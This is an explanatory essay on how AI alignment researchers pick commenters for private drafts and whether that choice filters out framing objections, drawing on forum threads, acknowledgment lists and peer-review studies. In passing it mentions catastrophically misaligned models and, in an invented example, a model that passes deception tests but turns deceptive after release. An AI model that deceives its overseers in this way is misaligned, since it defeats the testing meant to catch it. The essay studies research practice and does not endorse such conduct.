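# How authors choose readers for unpublished AI alignment drafts, and whether the choice favours insider agreement

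## How do alignment drafts circulate before publication, and who is asked to comment?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check their work. Evan Hubinger leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In his late 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he divides the task in two. He describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of getting a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that the good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned and the hard versions of both problems are mostly still to come.

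AI alignment research produces many arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Experiments can settle some of them, but the main check on the rest is critical reading, much of which happens before publication. The author shares a private draft, usually an online document that only invited commenters can open, and the commenters write their objections in the margin.

Authors choose who comments on their drafts. If they mostly ask people who already think as they do, dozens of people can read a draft without questioning its basic assumptions. The long list of acknowledgements can then make the published paper look as if it had survived hard questioning.

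Evidence about how alignment drafts circulate comes from the field itself. Most of it is testimony, found in forum threads where researchers describe their habits, in a few remarks about how particular organisations work, and in the acknowledgments of published documents. There is almost no systematic measurement.

### From private draft to published text

The most informative of those threads is *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, which Wei Dai opened in 2019 on LessWrong, a public forum where people post a lot of alignment writing. Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum, described the process more or less step by step in a long reply.

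An author writes up an idea in Google Docs and invites people to comment. The author may invite several groups at once or one after another, choosing each for the part of the argument it can best criticise. For plans, as opposed to papers, Raemon recommended first asking one or two people for a sanity check, and later asking perhaps four people with different perspectives to look for assumptions the author missed. Commenters respond to particular passages, reply to each other, and suggest and discuss new wording. The author revises the same document throughout, without announcing a new draft, and publishes it once it seems finished. The comments are not published with it. Raemon thought the main thing Google Docs lacked was a button to turn the marginal discussion into something the public can read.

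When a draft circulates privately, the author decides who reads it, which comments to act on, when to stop, and whether the public eventually learns about the objections the author rejected. In journal review, an editor picks the reviewers, usually keeps their names from the author, weighs their comments and decides whether to publish the paper. An author who wants to publish in a journal has to answer even objections that seem silly. With a private draft, the author can dismiss a comment without answering it, even if the commenter believes the whole project rests on a mistake. Some alignment authors commission full written assessments, but the author or the author's employer often still chooses the reviewers.

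Scholars in every discipline have long shown manuscripts to people they know. In most disciplines, the manuscript then goes to a journal. In alignment, a text may go straight from private draft to a forum or company website, and the field still treats it as part of its literature. Arb Research, a research group that reviewed technical AI safety work for 2025, covered blog posts as well as papers but left out what it called "gdoc samizdat", after the typescripts that Soviet dissidents copied and circulated by hand. The exclusion suggests that private documents were still common enough to mention, and that even people paid to survey the field could not count them.

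### Ten times the comments

Dai asked his question because he had noticed that the drafts he was invited to comment on quickly drew long discussions, often with ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a smaller public site for alignment researchers. Some commenters almost never wrote on public forums. Some comments only pointed out typos, but he thought many were substantive, and much of their content reached nobody else. Authors left points out because they disagreed with them or because the text was already too long.

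The tenfold figure is Dai's impression, and it probably overstates the general gap. He could compare only the drafts he had access to, and drafts that reach a well-known forum contributor are likely to be ones that many people want to read. Typo corrections also inflate the count, since hardly anyone posts those under a public essay. But even a quarter of the figure would mean two and a half times as much discussion in comments on private drafts as on the public page. None of the people who replied to Dai disputed the observation, and Raemon called it a major issue that the LessWrong team had thought about a lot.

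When an author accepts a criticism of a draft, the published essay incorporates its substance, though readers mostly can't tell that anyone raised it. The essay omits criticisms the author rejected, unless the author chooses to report them.

Participants in the thread discussed ways to make private comments on drafts public. Dai asked whether anyone used LessWrong's feature for sharing drafts, where comments might later become public. Another participant suggested that commenters could rework their private remarks and post them under the published piece. The reply was that people don't do this in practice, and that an occasional reminder will not change the incentives.

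### Why authors want to choose

The suggestion about reworking comments came from Thrasymachus, the thread's main defender of the status quo. He is Gregory Lewis, because *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* credits "commenter Thrasymachus" with a statistical essay that Lewis wrote, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). He said he preferred and practised private circulation, and gave three reasons from the author's point of view.

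He usually knows who is likely to improve a draft, so he can send it to the best critics. If he sent it to everyone, the average quality of the feedback would almost certainly fall.

An author who shares a draft privately can also draw on existing relationships. By sending someone a draft, the author implicitly promises to take that person's criticism seriously, which no author promises everyone who might comment on a public post. This encourages the commenter to put work in, and the exchange may strengthen the relationship for next time.

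Sharing drafts privately also lets him make mistakes out of public view. If a draft contains a serious or embarrassing error, or a sentence that someone could read as objectionable, he would rather a commenter caught it than have it stay in an internet archive permanently. He added that people inside and outside the community had a history of seizing on offhand remarks and inferring serious faults in the speaker.

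These are sensible reasons, but in the first, "best critic" means someone likely to improve the piece, which is different from someone likely to think it misconceived. Hubinger's essay shows the difference. It opens with a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that sets out possible levels of difficulty for alignment, from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. It then gives probabilities for three ways in which training could produce a catastrophically misaligned model. Hubinger has lowered his estimate for the first, misalignment from pre-training alone, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

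If a commenter replies that 1–5% is still too high, that is a correction, and the draft can accept it without changing the structure of its argument. A framing objection criticises the assumptions a draft starts from, which include how it poses its question, how it divides the question up and what it chooses to model. For example, a commenter might object that difficulty does not lie along a single scale, or that a list of three faults in training leaves out what companies and governments will do with the systems.

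A higher average quality of comments is what an author should want when looking for wrong numbers and broken steps, but the average matters much less for objections to the draft's framing. For those, one comment from an unlikely reader may be more useful than forty competent ones. The author is poorly placed to guess who that reader is, because the objection would be to assumptions the author has not thought to question.

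Lewis's second reason has a related effect. People tend to form relationships with people who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Among alignment researchers, the resemblance that matters is in beliefs, training, employer or funder. An author who works through existing relationships will get commenters who resemble them, even without wishing to avoid criticism. This isn't inevitable, because an author with full control over the invitations can widen the circle as easily as narrow it. Raemon advised seeking out disparate groups and people with different perspectives. Nobody in the thread could say how often authors do this.

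Lewis also argued that the field as a whole divides the labour between private and public stages. Small networks refine early work at low stakes, the author then publishes with his or her reputation behind the result, and public argument, which Lewis was happy to see adversarial, takes over. He acknowledged that the first stage fails when a preselected network turns out to have been an echo chamber, and he relied on the public stage to expose the objection it neglected.

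That is a fair answer if public discussion draws enough capable critics, but Dai's observation gives some reason to doubt that it does. If the discussion in the margins of drafts is several times larger than the public one, and includes people who rarely write in public, then a good share of the available critical effort may already be spent by the time an essay appears.

### Comfort, hazard and convenience

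The author's reasons explain why people are invited to comment, but not why busy people accept and then write so much. The other answers in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* are mainly about the commenters' reasons.

People comment on drafts in Google Docs partly because it is convenient. Several people mentioned that a comment there attaches to a specific line, so the commenter doesn't have to quote the text and explain the context. One added that an invitation makes people feel that the author wants their opinion in particular. Lukas Gloor said that polishing a comment for the public takes him roughly three to five times as long, which often removes his motivation to comment at all. Another contributor guessed that without karma, the forum's voting score, people don't worry about losing points.

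The other reasons concern exposure. ESRogs thought people avoided going on the record with a passing thought, especially when they represent an organisation. Raemon said that when someone makes a careless remark in public, critics attack a point that was never central, some of them for social reasons, and the person must either spend hours on a side issue or appear to be ignoring a critic. Oliver Habryka, who posts as habryka, argued that collaborative conversation requires trust, and that a conversation tends to settle near the lowest level of trust between any two participants. A large audience almost always contains two people who do not trust each other, so he expected conversation there to be more combative.

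If Habryka is right, adding one known opponent to a document full of friends may bring in the missing objection but also make the friends more guarded. An author could avoid this by giving the opponent a separate copy, which Raemon's practice of going to different groups in turn would allow.

Alignment researchers have a further reason for privacy that most fields lack, because some of their findings may be information hazards, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. The typical example is a technique that helps with safety but would also speed up the development of more powerful AI. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a forum post of September 2022, describes an imaginary independent researcher who discovers such a technique by chance. She ought to tell someone, but telling the wrong person could do great damage, and she has no close working relationships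 in the field to help her find the right one.

The post's author observed that informal social networks already handled such material to some degree, by passing Google Docs around, but were hard to extend safely. The author proposed a central hub to which anyone could submit work, with graded permissions to read it and legal guarantees of secrecy. A follow-up described conversations with about a dozen people in the field, who thought the hub might be useful if it took off. However, nobody was keen to coordinate it, and it did not solve a problem that any of them had. The author also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit only what they were willing to publish openly. The informal networks therefore remained in use.

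Some drafts are kept private because of information hazards, but probably not most. Raemon mentioned these hazards, but thought that a lot of documents were kept private less for literal secrecy than for a general sense of safety. When a draft does contain such hazards, fewer people are likely to be asked to comment, because an author who fears a leak will choose commenters for trustworthiness as well as competence, and a stranger's trustworthiness is hard to judge.

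### Friends, colleagues, funders and critics

People who comment on alignment drafts fall roughly into four groups, which overlap a lot because the field is small. Each group offers something the others can't easily supply, and each has something to lose.

Friends are the easiest readers to ask and the most willing to share half-formed thoughts. Gloor's example was a comment of the form "AIs might do such-and-such", followed by an elaborate sequence of actions. People who know him well will not take this as a confident prediction, but in public he would feel a strong urge to hedge it, however tedious that was. An author therefore gets speculation from friends that would never appear under a published post, and early in a project it can be the most useful material of all. Friends also have a friendship to protect and expect to send round a draft of their own before long, so it is easier for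 them to say that section three is confusing than that the last six months of work rest on an error.

Colleagues share context with the author and are often obliged to read drafts. At Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, staff comment on work in progress every week as part of the job, according to a staff member's comment under *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*. The same person warned that someone who dislikes a fair amount of feedback might not fit in. Colleagues may also know relevant unpublished results that no outsider could supply. Hubinger's essay began as an internal Anthropic document about a month before the public version.

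But colleagues share the author's stake in their employer's reputation, and often the author's research programme. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai worries that people's identities, livelihoods and social status become tied to the approach they work on. He was writing about movements that form around unsolved problems, but the worry extends fairly easily to a team inside a company. A colleague who objects to a draft's framing may also be questioning the basis of their own job. Organisations can see this problem themselves. The Forethought comment, for example, expressed the hope that a round of hiring would bring in more perspectives.

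Funders see proposals from many groups, so they can tell an author which rival has already tried an idea. *Open Thread 445*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Resolution, a very new alignment organisation, had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. A grantmaker that has put that much into one approach has a motive to think well of it, but also an unusually strong motive to learn early if it will fail. Authors will find it hard to ignore a comment from someone who may decide on their next grant, whatever the comment's merits. Coefficient Giving also paid for the 2025 field review by Arb Research, so it funds people who survey the field as well as people who do the research. The public record doesn't show how often funders comment on private drafts.

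Known critics, people who have publicly disagreed with the author's approach, are the most likely to object to a draft's framing. They also bring the most work and risk for the author. They share fewer of the draft's assumptions and need more explanation, they may reject the exercise altogether, and they get an early look at an argument they may later attack in print. Critics, in turn, risk wasting their effort. Lewis conceded that a critic's careful remarks may have no effect, though he meant remarks made in public. When the remarks are on a private draft, the author can ignore them without anyone else finding out, and may still thank the critic by name. Commenters of every kind may also hold back for fear that a poor or unwelcome remark will keep them from being invited again.

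Some people are never asked to comment. The imaginary researchers in the 2022 post have no trusted contacts, so they cannot find out whether their work is redundant. A newcomer commented on the post that he faced exactly this problem a few days into trying to do such research. He was advised to ask in public about anything safe, write politely to people in the field, and look at training programmes such as AI Safety Camp.

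Lewis considered exclusion the biggest flaw in the system he was defending. He proposed that insiders watch for good comments on public forums and consider sending their next drafts to the people who wrote them. Someone replied in the thread that insiders generally do not do this. Another participant, who was evidently not an outsider, had seen a couple of important drafts only after finding out about them by accident and asking for access.

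### Four acknowledgment lists

Testimony shows how authors think about choosing readers. The closest thing to a public record of whom they chose is the acknowledgment list, which names the people an author thanks for comments. Four documents from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of what these lists contain. They do not include AI 2027, a widely read scenario whose early readers are a separate case.

The first of the four documents is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that covers misalignment among other dangers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates its publication to 26 January 2026. The second is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic released five days earlier. It sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude,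 and is used in Claude's training. The third is Hubinger's essay. The fourth, and the only one from outside Anthropic, is an October 2026 post by Arcadia Impact's alignment team about a system for automating research. *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026), a Russian feed of LessWrong posts, carried it.

None of the lists gives affiliations, so the placements below are based on the jobs people publicly held at about the time. They are approximate, since someone may have changed jobs.

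| Document | People thanked by name | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* | 19 | About 18 at Anthropic; 1 at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit |
| Amodei | 8, plus "very many" unnamed Anthropic staff | 3 at universities, 2 at foreign-policy institutes, 1 at Google DeepMind, 2 not placed |
| Askell and colleagues | 15 external reviewers, plus unnamed colleagues | 2 Catholic clergy; 13 not placed |
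| Arcadia Impact post, in *Новости LessWrong.com* | 4 | Not placed |

The figure of fifteen for the constitution comes from *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Willison was struck that the list included a parish priest with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

The first two rows differ mostly because Hubinger and Amodei wrote their acknowledgements differently. Hubinger named his commenters one by one, and almost all are colleagues. Amodei named eight people, most of them from elsewhere, and thanked "very many" staff in a single phrase. Those staff presumably outnumber the eight, so counting only the names would wrongly suggest that his essay had hardly any insider readers. Hubinger may have had mostly internal readers simply because his essay grew out of an internal document. He thanks people for discussions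 as well as comments, so some of the nineteen may never have commented on the draft.

A reader's employer is only a rough guide to independence. Richard Fontaine, one of two people on Amodei's list who work at foreign-policy institutes, counts as an outsider by employer, but he also sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of Anthropic's board. The field is also small enough that the same people write one document and comment on another. The constitution lists Olah and Jared Kaplan as authors, and both are among the nineteen people on Hubinger's list.

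Three of the four documents come from a single company, so the table shows very little about alignment writing in general. Even a large, representative sample would have two gaps that counting could not fill.

An acknowledgment list omits people who were asked to comment but declined or never replied. An author who invites five known critics and gets five refusals ends up with the same list as an author who invites none, so readers cannot tell from the list whether the author sought opposing views. Some commenters may also prefer to go unnamed, especially critics who do not want to seem to endorse the paper.

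The other is that affiliation does not reveal opinion. Hubinger writes that his view is close to one marked "Anthropic" on Olah's graph, which suggests that a recognisable house view exists. But the eighteen colleagues may not all hold it, since people on the same team can disagree about whether alignment is hard at all. The one commenter from Redwood may hold it too, since even people at rival companies can share every assumption that matters. Being thanked for a comment also does not mean agreeing with the text, though readers may take it that way. That would be social proof, which means treating other people's apparent approval as evidence that something is right.

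## How could choosing like-minded readers remove objections to a draft's framing?

An author invites people to comment on a private draft, some of them reply, those who reply decide what to say, and the author decides what to keep. An objection to the draft's framing can be lost before publication at any of these four steps, even if everyone acts sensibly and no one suppresses it.

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company drafts a proposal for testing new models for deception before release, and estimates that the tests would catch 90% of deceptive models. One commenter might offer a correction, that the true figure is closer to 70%. Another might think she is testing at the wrong time, because a model that passed every test could become deceptive after release, when it may keep notes from one job to the next and exchange messages with thousands of other AI agents. This second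 comment is a framing objection, because it challenges her assumption that a model stays as it was on the day of the tests.

### Invitations and replies

The author wants better tests, so she invites people who build tests. Most of them already think testing before release is important, or they would have chosen other work. An engineer who maintains software in daily use, or someone who investigates industrial accidents, would be more likely to think of the objection, but she doesn't think to invite either.

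Even if an author invites someone who objects to the draft's framing, that person has less reason to reply than the other readers. A reader who accepts the framing can leave twenty useful comments in an hour. The sceptic has to explain to a near-stranger why months of work may be beside the point, and can hardly expect her to drop the project. Not replying is easier, and the author will probably assume the sceptic was too busy.

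Sceptics may also leave the author's circle. Wei Dai wrote in 2019 that he knew of at least one person who had quit an AI safety organisation partly because they became convinced that safe and competitive AI was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach would not work. A draft sent round the office no longer reaches people who have left, though the author can still write to them.

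### What commenters feel free to say

In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, Lewis proposed that insiders invite people who comment well in public. The proposal made Dai anxious. He expected that if he made a dumb comment or failed to contribute something good, he would miss future drafts and a lot of good arguments, since many drafts come out much later or never. He had already found out about a couple of important drafts only by accident. He also felt he had to make a good first impression on people in the document who never wrote in public and so had never met him.

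Raemon had been saying that private documents appeal to people because they feel safe in them, and he said this significantly changed his view. He had spoken to only one other person with the same experience. Rohin Shah, another participant, had felt it too, though not strongly or often. These reports are very little evidence about how common the fear is. Raemon added that he would probably feel it himself in a document above his current standing or among people he didn't know well, which is a newcomer's usual position.

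Commenters who fear losing their invitations are probably more likely to withhold objections to a draft's framing than corrections. Pointing out a typo doesn't put an invitation at risk, but a commenter who questions the premise may be repeating something the author settled years ago in another document, and has no way to check.

Raemon thought conversation improves when people sense that the author has filtered the other commenters for "on-the-same-page-ness". He was probably thinking of how people argue, since he had described a range of styles, from open verbal combat to mutual curiosity and beyond, and said that Google Docs let authors pick people who want the same kind of conversation. An author can want that without wanting agreement, but it is hard in practice to select for one and not the other, because a person who rejects a document's premise will often seem unhelpful however politely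 they object.

Evan R. Murphy suggested that Google Docs could let people hide their comments from everyone but the author, or hide their names from other commenters. Either setting would help with first impressions, but it wouldn't help someone who worries about what the author thinks, since the author decides whom to invite next.

The way people comment in Google Docs probably matters too. Each comment is attached to a passage, which suits corrections. A commenter who doubts the 90% can select the number and suggest a better one. A commenter who thinks the tests come at the wrong time has nothing to select, because the author never wrote that models stay the same after release. They can attach a long comment to the title or send an email, and no doubt some people do. Still, the author can clear forty small comments in an afternoon and see the document improve, while no edit would settle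 the long one. This is an inference from how the tool works, and nobody in the thread measured it. It is consistent with one example, in which Nate Soares used a full written review to object to the framing of a well-known report on AI risk.

### What the author keeps

An author can change 90% to 70% in a minute, but accepting the objection about timing would mean writing a different paper. She can fairly reply that behaviour after release is outside the scope of this one and mark the comment as resolved. If she is conscientious, she also adds a sentence to the limitations. Her readers then see a note about scope, but not the commenter's argument that the project had the wrong target.

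A made-up example shows how the chance of losing an objection grows at each step. Suppose sixty people could comment usefully on a draft and six of them would think of a particular objection, but only one of the six is among the thirty people the author knows well. If she invites ten of those thirty at random, the chance of including that person is 1/3. If the person replies half the time, raises the objection in half of those replies, and persuades her to keep it in half of those cases, the chance that it appears in the published paper is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 4%.

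If she had drawn ten names from all sixty, the chance would have been about 11%. That is nearly three times as high but still low, because people who hold the objection are just as likely to ignore the invitation or keep quiet, and she is just as likely to turn them down. If they all replied and spoke up, the chance would rise to about 34%.

### The documents on global coordination

Dai may also have come across a real case. In 2019 he asked publicly who was thinking about how countries and companies could coordinate on AI. A source told him there was a fair amount of private discussion, and someone then gave him access to a sample of the documents.

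Their authors, researchers on AI governance, all seemed to him to assume that a reasonable level of investment in technical safety would produce a safe and competitive AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and a competitive one would not lose out to systems built with less care. On that assumption, the main problem is a race to the bottom, in which some developers underinvest in safety to get ahead. But technical safety researchers often suggested that no feasible level of investment might be enough, so the world would at some point have to stop, limit or slow AI development. If they were right, the governance researchers were working on the wrong coordination problem.

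Dai didn't say how many documents he had read. He called the sample small but at least somewhat representative, and asked others whether his impression was correct. One person said the impression matched their experience of governance researchers who weren't very involved in technical work, except for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. OpenAI's GPT-2 was new at the time, so none of this is evidence of what governance researchers assume now.

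The documents can't show whether anyone raised the objection or, if someone did, at which step it was dropped. Dai's other remarks suggest that some technical researchers kept quiet. One had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually contribute to a safe, competitive AI, but as far as he knew had never written anything like that publicly. He thought most safety researchers did not see it as their job to produce evidence that the problem was hard. If he persuaded a few of them to speak to governance researchers, he expected the governance researchers to dismiss them as outliers. Someone replied that their own impressions were very different, but that the two of them could not settle the disagreement without discussing particular people.

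The governance researchers may also have made the assumption on purpose. Another participant put the chance of the extreme cooperation Dai wanted at about 5%, and was happy for a good share of governance researchers to build their credibility by working on milder measures that were more likely to happen. An author who reasons like this has considered the objection and set it aside, but unless the author says so in the document, readers can't tell whether the author ever thought of it.

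If Dai's impression was right, the objection was common among people in the same small field, and a governance researcher could have emailed many of them. An author could have missed it just by choosing readers by specialism.

### Cremer's argument against value-alignment

Carla Zoe Cremer described a similar process in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Her evidence is about that movement rather than alignment research, though the two share some people and funding. She used "value-alignment" to mean agreement among the movement's members, not the alignment of AI systems.

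She accepted that agreement is efficient, since a team that had to keep debating whether the scientific method works would get little else done. But a group that recruits for agreement also collects assumptions that nobody examines. She distinguished mute assumptions, which people hold without recognising them as assumptions, from implicit ones, which people know have alternatives but accept without examining properly. In the testing example, the author's belief that models stay the same after release is mute if the alternative never occurred to her, and implicit if it did and she moved on. The author could find an implicit assumption by rereading her draft carefully, but she needs someone else to find a mute one.

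Cremer thought the agreement reinforced itself, because leaders fund and hire people who think as they do and members defer to leaders they consider exceptionally clever. A member puzzled by a leader's decision may disagree with it or may not have understood it, so they risk looking slow if they speak up. Minor disagreement is welcome because it shows critical thinking, but deep disagreement is harder to voice. A commenter could hold back an objection to a draft's framing for this reason, even if they weren't worried about being invited again.

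Her figures were about ethics. In 2019, 81% of surveyed effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right, against 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. She allowed that the effective altruists might be correct, and offered selection and groupthink as the alternative explanation. The rest of her evidence came from her own experience between 2015 and 2020. She was fairly confident that the mechanism was sound in theory but said she did not know how far it operated in practice.

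One reader shared a critic's concern about hero worship but found her examples, friendly remarks to a speaker in a public question session, ordinary. Her essay also received many upvotes, which counts against the claim that effective altruism filters out deep criticism. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* replies more broadly that good-faith critiques tend to be received very positively on the movement's forum, and cites a $100,000 incentive for criticism. But the friendly critiques it describes tell effective altruists how to do better "by your own lights", so they accept the movement's aims and many of its starting assumptions.

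Two later pieces support Cremer's view. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* argues that members mostly use the term to mean agreement with a set of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely to mean dedication to doing good. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* adds that grantmakers appear to have very similar backgrounds and opinions. The first borrows reforms from Cremer and the second relies partly on her later experience, so neither is fully independent support.

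### What happened to *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp set out to publish an objection to the framing of existential risk studies. They argued that the field's existing approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, a cluster of assumptions about the value of a vast, technologically advanced future.

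In a 2021 forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how reviewers had responded to the draft. The published paper was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and she and Luke Kemp had chosen about half of them expecting them to be sceptical. Many effective altruists argued with the pair respectfully and improved the paper. Others said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate, and that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, these people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, though she gave no figures. Some people who agreed with the paper asked her not to name them.

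Funders answered quickly. William MacAskill, a prominent figure in the movement, had only skimmed the paper but offered to help fund in-depth critical work. A grantmaker said he would not hold such criticisms against the authors or their institutions when making decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble with funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp had said they did not know whether the fears were justified. The replies are some evidence that the fears were exaggerated, but people who believe a funder will punish criticism keep quiet even if they are wrong.

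Other readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reviews. A commenter called Rubi found it poorly argued and far too broad, and asked how the authors could have consulted more than twenty people, half of them sceptics, without presenting a single case for differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The authors had called the idea's advantages over outright bans unclear. Another commenter said that if no reviewer had made the case for it, that was evidence about how the authors had chosen reviewers, and if some had, the authors should have addressed it. Cremer replied that arguments for the idea did exist, that the authors were criticising the lack of peer-reviewed evidence, and that nobody asks other work in the field to answer every possible counterargument.

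She did not say whether any reviewer had raised the objection. Readers knew roughly how many people had reviewed the paper, and even how many were likely to disagree, but they could not tell whether her choice of reviewers had kept an obvious objection from being raised or whether she had heard it and left it out. Authors who set out to challenge a consensus can drop objections in the same way as authors who share it.

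Another possible reason for the hostility emerged later. Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of effective altruism, had worked on an early version of the paper. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres, that the paper had since become entirely different, and that the reviewers she described knew nothing of the earlier collaboration. She also said they had parted partly because many effective altruists would discount arguments with Torres's name on them.

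### The case for a close circle

Dai's observation can also support the defence. The technical researchers who doubted that safe, competitive AGI was achievable were insiders, and so were the governance researchers who assumed it was. In the discussion of *Democratising Risk*, funders publicly contradicted what senior scholars had been saying in private. People who share employers, funders and friends can still disagree widely, and an author who knows them well knows where they disagree.

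Readers who are sure of an author's friendship can tell her that the project is a mistake, so trust can do more than a wider choice of readers to get an objection published. With the made-up numbers above, an author who invites ten people from her own thirty has about a 17% chance of publishing the objection if they all reply and say exactly what they think. An author who invites ten of the sixty has an 11% chance if her commenters hold back half the time at each step.

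Outsiders also take up time by raising points that insiders have already dealt with. Raemon noted that a criticism can look reasonable to an onlooker when the author has had the same conversation ten times. John Halstead made this complaint about the paper's treatment of expected value, the practice of weighing outcomes by their probability. The method gives strange results when a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Halstead replied that proponents of the techno-utopian approach had first raised the problem in the academic literature and were the main people trying to solve it. Another commenter listed warnings, dating back to 2008, against fanatical readings of longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. That commenter admitted to not having read the relevant section yet. If informed critics working inside the field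 get this response, a stranger's comments will probably repeat even more old points.

Much of this seems right, but it depends on at least one person in the close circle holding the objection. In the example, one person among thirty did. If nobody had, even complete candour would have had no chance of revealing it, and Cremer's mute assumptions are the ones most likely to go unquestioned by everyone in a circle. The complaint about old points also holds only if the answers are public, as Halstead's were. When an author has answered a point only in the margins of private drafts, outsiders will keep raising it because they cannot know that anyone replied.

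### Whether publication brings the objection back

Lewis's remedy for an echo chamber was public argument after publication. That can work only if the author publishes the text and someone who holds the objection comes across it and posts the objection publicly.

Documents that are never published can still influence people. In one forum discussion of such documents, a participant said it seemed right to give a bit more weight to someone's views on when advanced AI will arrive after hearing that they had written 200 pages about it.

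Publication helps most when nobody in the author's circle has thought of the objection. An accident investigator whom the author never considered inviting may find the paper and see the problem at once. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* gives some idea of how much these chance readers matter. Of the people who said how they had found Felicifia, a public discussion forum, more than half had stumbled on it through Google rather than through friends or links.

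Public commenting works less well when a commenter has already raised the objection privately and the author has rejected it. That commenter is best placed to repeat the objection, but has already failed to persuade the author. As someone told Lewis, people don't in practice repost their private comments. Other readers then see no such objection under the paper, and can't tell whether nobody thought of it, the author had a good answer, or she decided it was out of scope.

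Dai's report on the coordination documents is an exception. He described the assumption without quoting anyone, and a reader thanked him for making the most useful part public while revealing so little of the rest. The report required someone who had seen the private documents, followed the technical discussion and preferred to comment in public.

Publishing *Democratising Risk* also drew responses that 28 versions had not, including the funders' assurances and detailed public counterarguments. But private supporters who wanted to remain unnamed could still stay silent after publication, so the public thread probably understated the support for it.

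Lewis said that commenters can decline to give private feedback to authors who repeatedly neglect it. Authors are more likely to act on a corrected number than on an objection to the whole approach, so the commenters who give up will tend to be the ones who question framings, and fewer of them will read the next draft.

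## Do reviewers chosen by the author, or close to the author, judge more kindly?

Many scientific journals ask authors to suggest reviewers. The editor invites some of them and finds others independently, so a manuscript often gets one review of each kind. Researchers have compared these pairs to measure whether reviewers suggested by the author are kinder than those the editor finds. They have also studied whether reviewers favour people they have worked with or whose work they know. The measurements come from journals and a medical funder, not from alignment research, and reviewing for a journal is a different job from commenting on a private draft.

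### Equally thorough reviews, kinder recommendations

Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), in *Differences in review quality and recommendations for publication between peer reviewers*, studied 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten medical journals. Editors chose reviewers as usual. If none of them was on the author's list, an administrator requested an extra review from someone who was. Trained raters, who did not know which kind of reviewer had written each review, scored it from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the reviewer had identified the method's strengths and weaknesses and supported comments with evidence from the paper. Reviews by author-suggested reviewers averaged 2.58 and those by editor-chosen reviewers 2.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

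Among author-suggested reviewers, 57% recommended accepting the manuscript with minor changes or none, compared with 46% of editor-chosen reviewers. Rejection was recommended by 13% of author-suggested reviewers and 24% of editor-chosen ones.

Wager, Parkin and Tamber found much the same in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (2006), which compared pairs of reviews for 100 manuscripts at BioMed Central's medical journals. The reviews were of similar quality, but 47 author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance and 10 recommended rejection, compared with 35 and 23 of the editor-chosen reviewers. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues scored 800 reports from three journals in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (2015). They also found that the two groups' reports were of equal quality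 but that author-suggested reviewers made kinder recommendations. At two of the journals, only 2–5% of author-suggested reviewers recommended rejection.

Reviewers might be kinder because the author will see their names. At the *BMJ*, where reviewers signed their reports, Schroter and colleagues found that the odds of an author-suggested reviewer recommending acceptance were 12.4 times those of an editor-chosen one, against 1.64 times at the journals with anonymous reviewers. But the *BMJ* figure is based on only 49 manuscripts, and the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.6 to 96. Better evidence comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who compared a journal that used signed reviews with a similar one that used anonymous reviews, and followed a third through its switch from signed to anonymous. Author-suggested reviewers were kinder under both systems, so the lack of anonymity can't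 fully explain their kindness.

Publishing the comments doesn't seem to remove the gap either. *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* publishes reviewers' comments alongside the manuscript but keeps their formal ratings private. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, examined 135 of the journal's manuscripts that had one reviewer suggested by the author and one chosen by the editor. The author-suggested reviewer made the more favourable recommendation in 22% of cases and the editor-chosen reviewer in 11%. They agreed on the rest.

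Across all 1,145 reviews, Bornmann and Daniel estimated that editor-chosen reviewers' ratings were 30–42% less favourable than those of author-suggested reviewers, after allowing for how often each paper was later cited. The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because they describe changes in odds. The average recommendations were only 0.13 points apart on a four-point scale. On 24 manuscripts, both reviewers gave identical marks for scientific significance, scientific quality and presentation. A few of these pairs still disagreed about publication, and each time the author-suggested reviewer was kinder.

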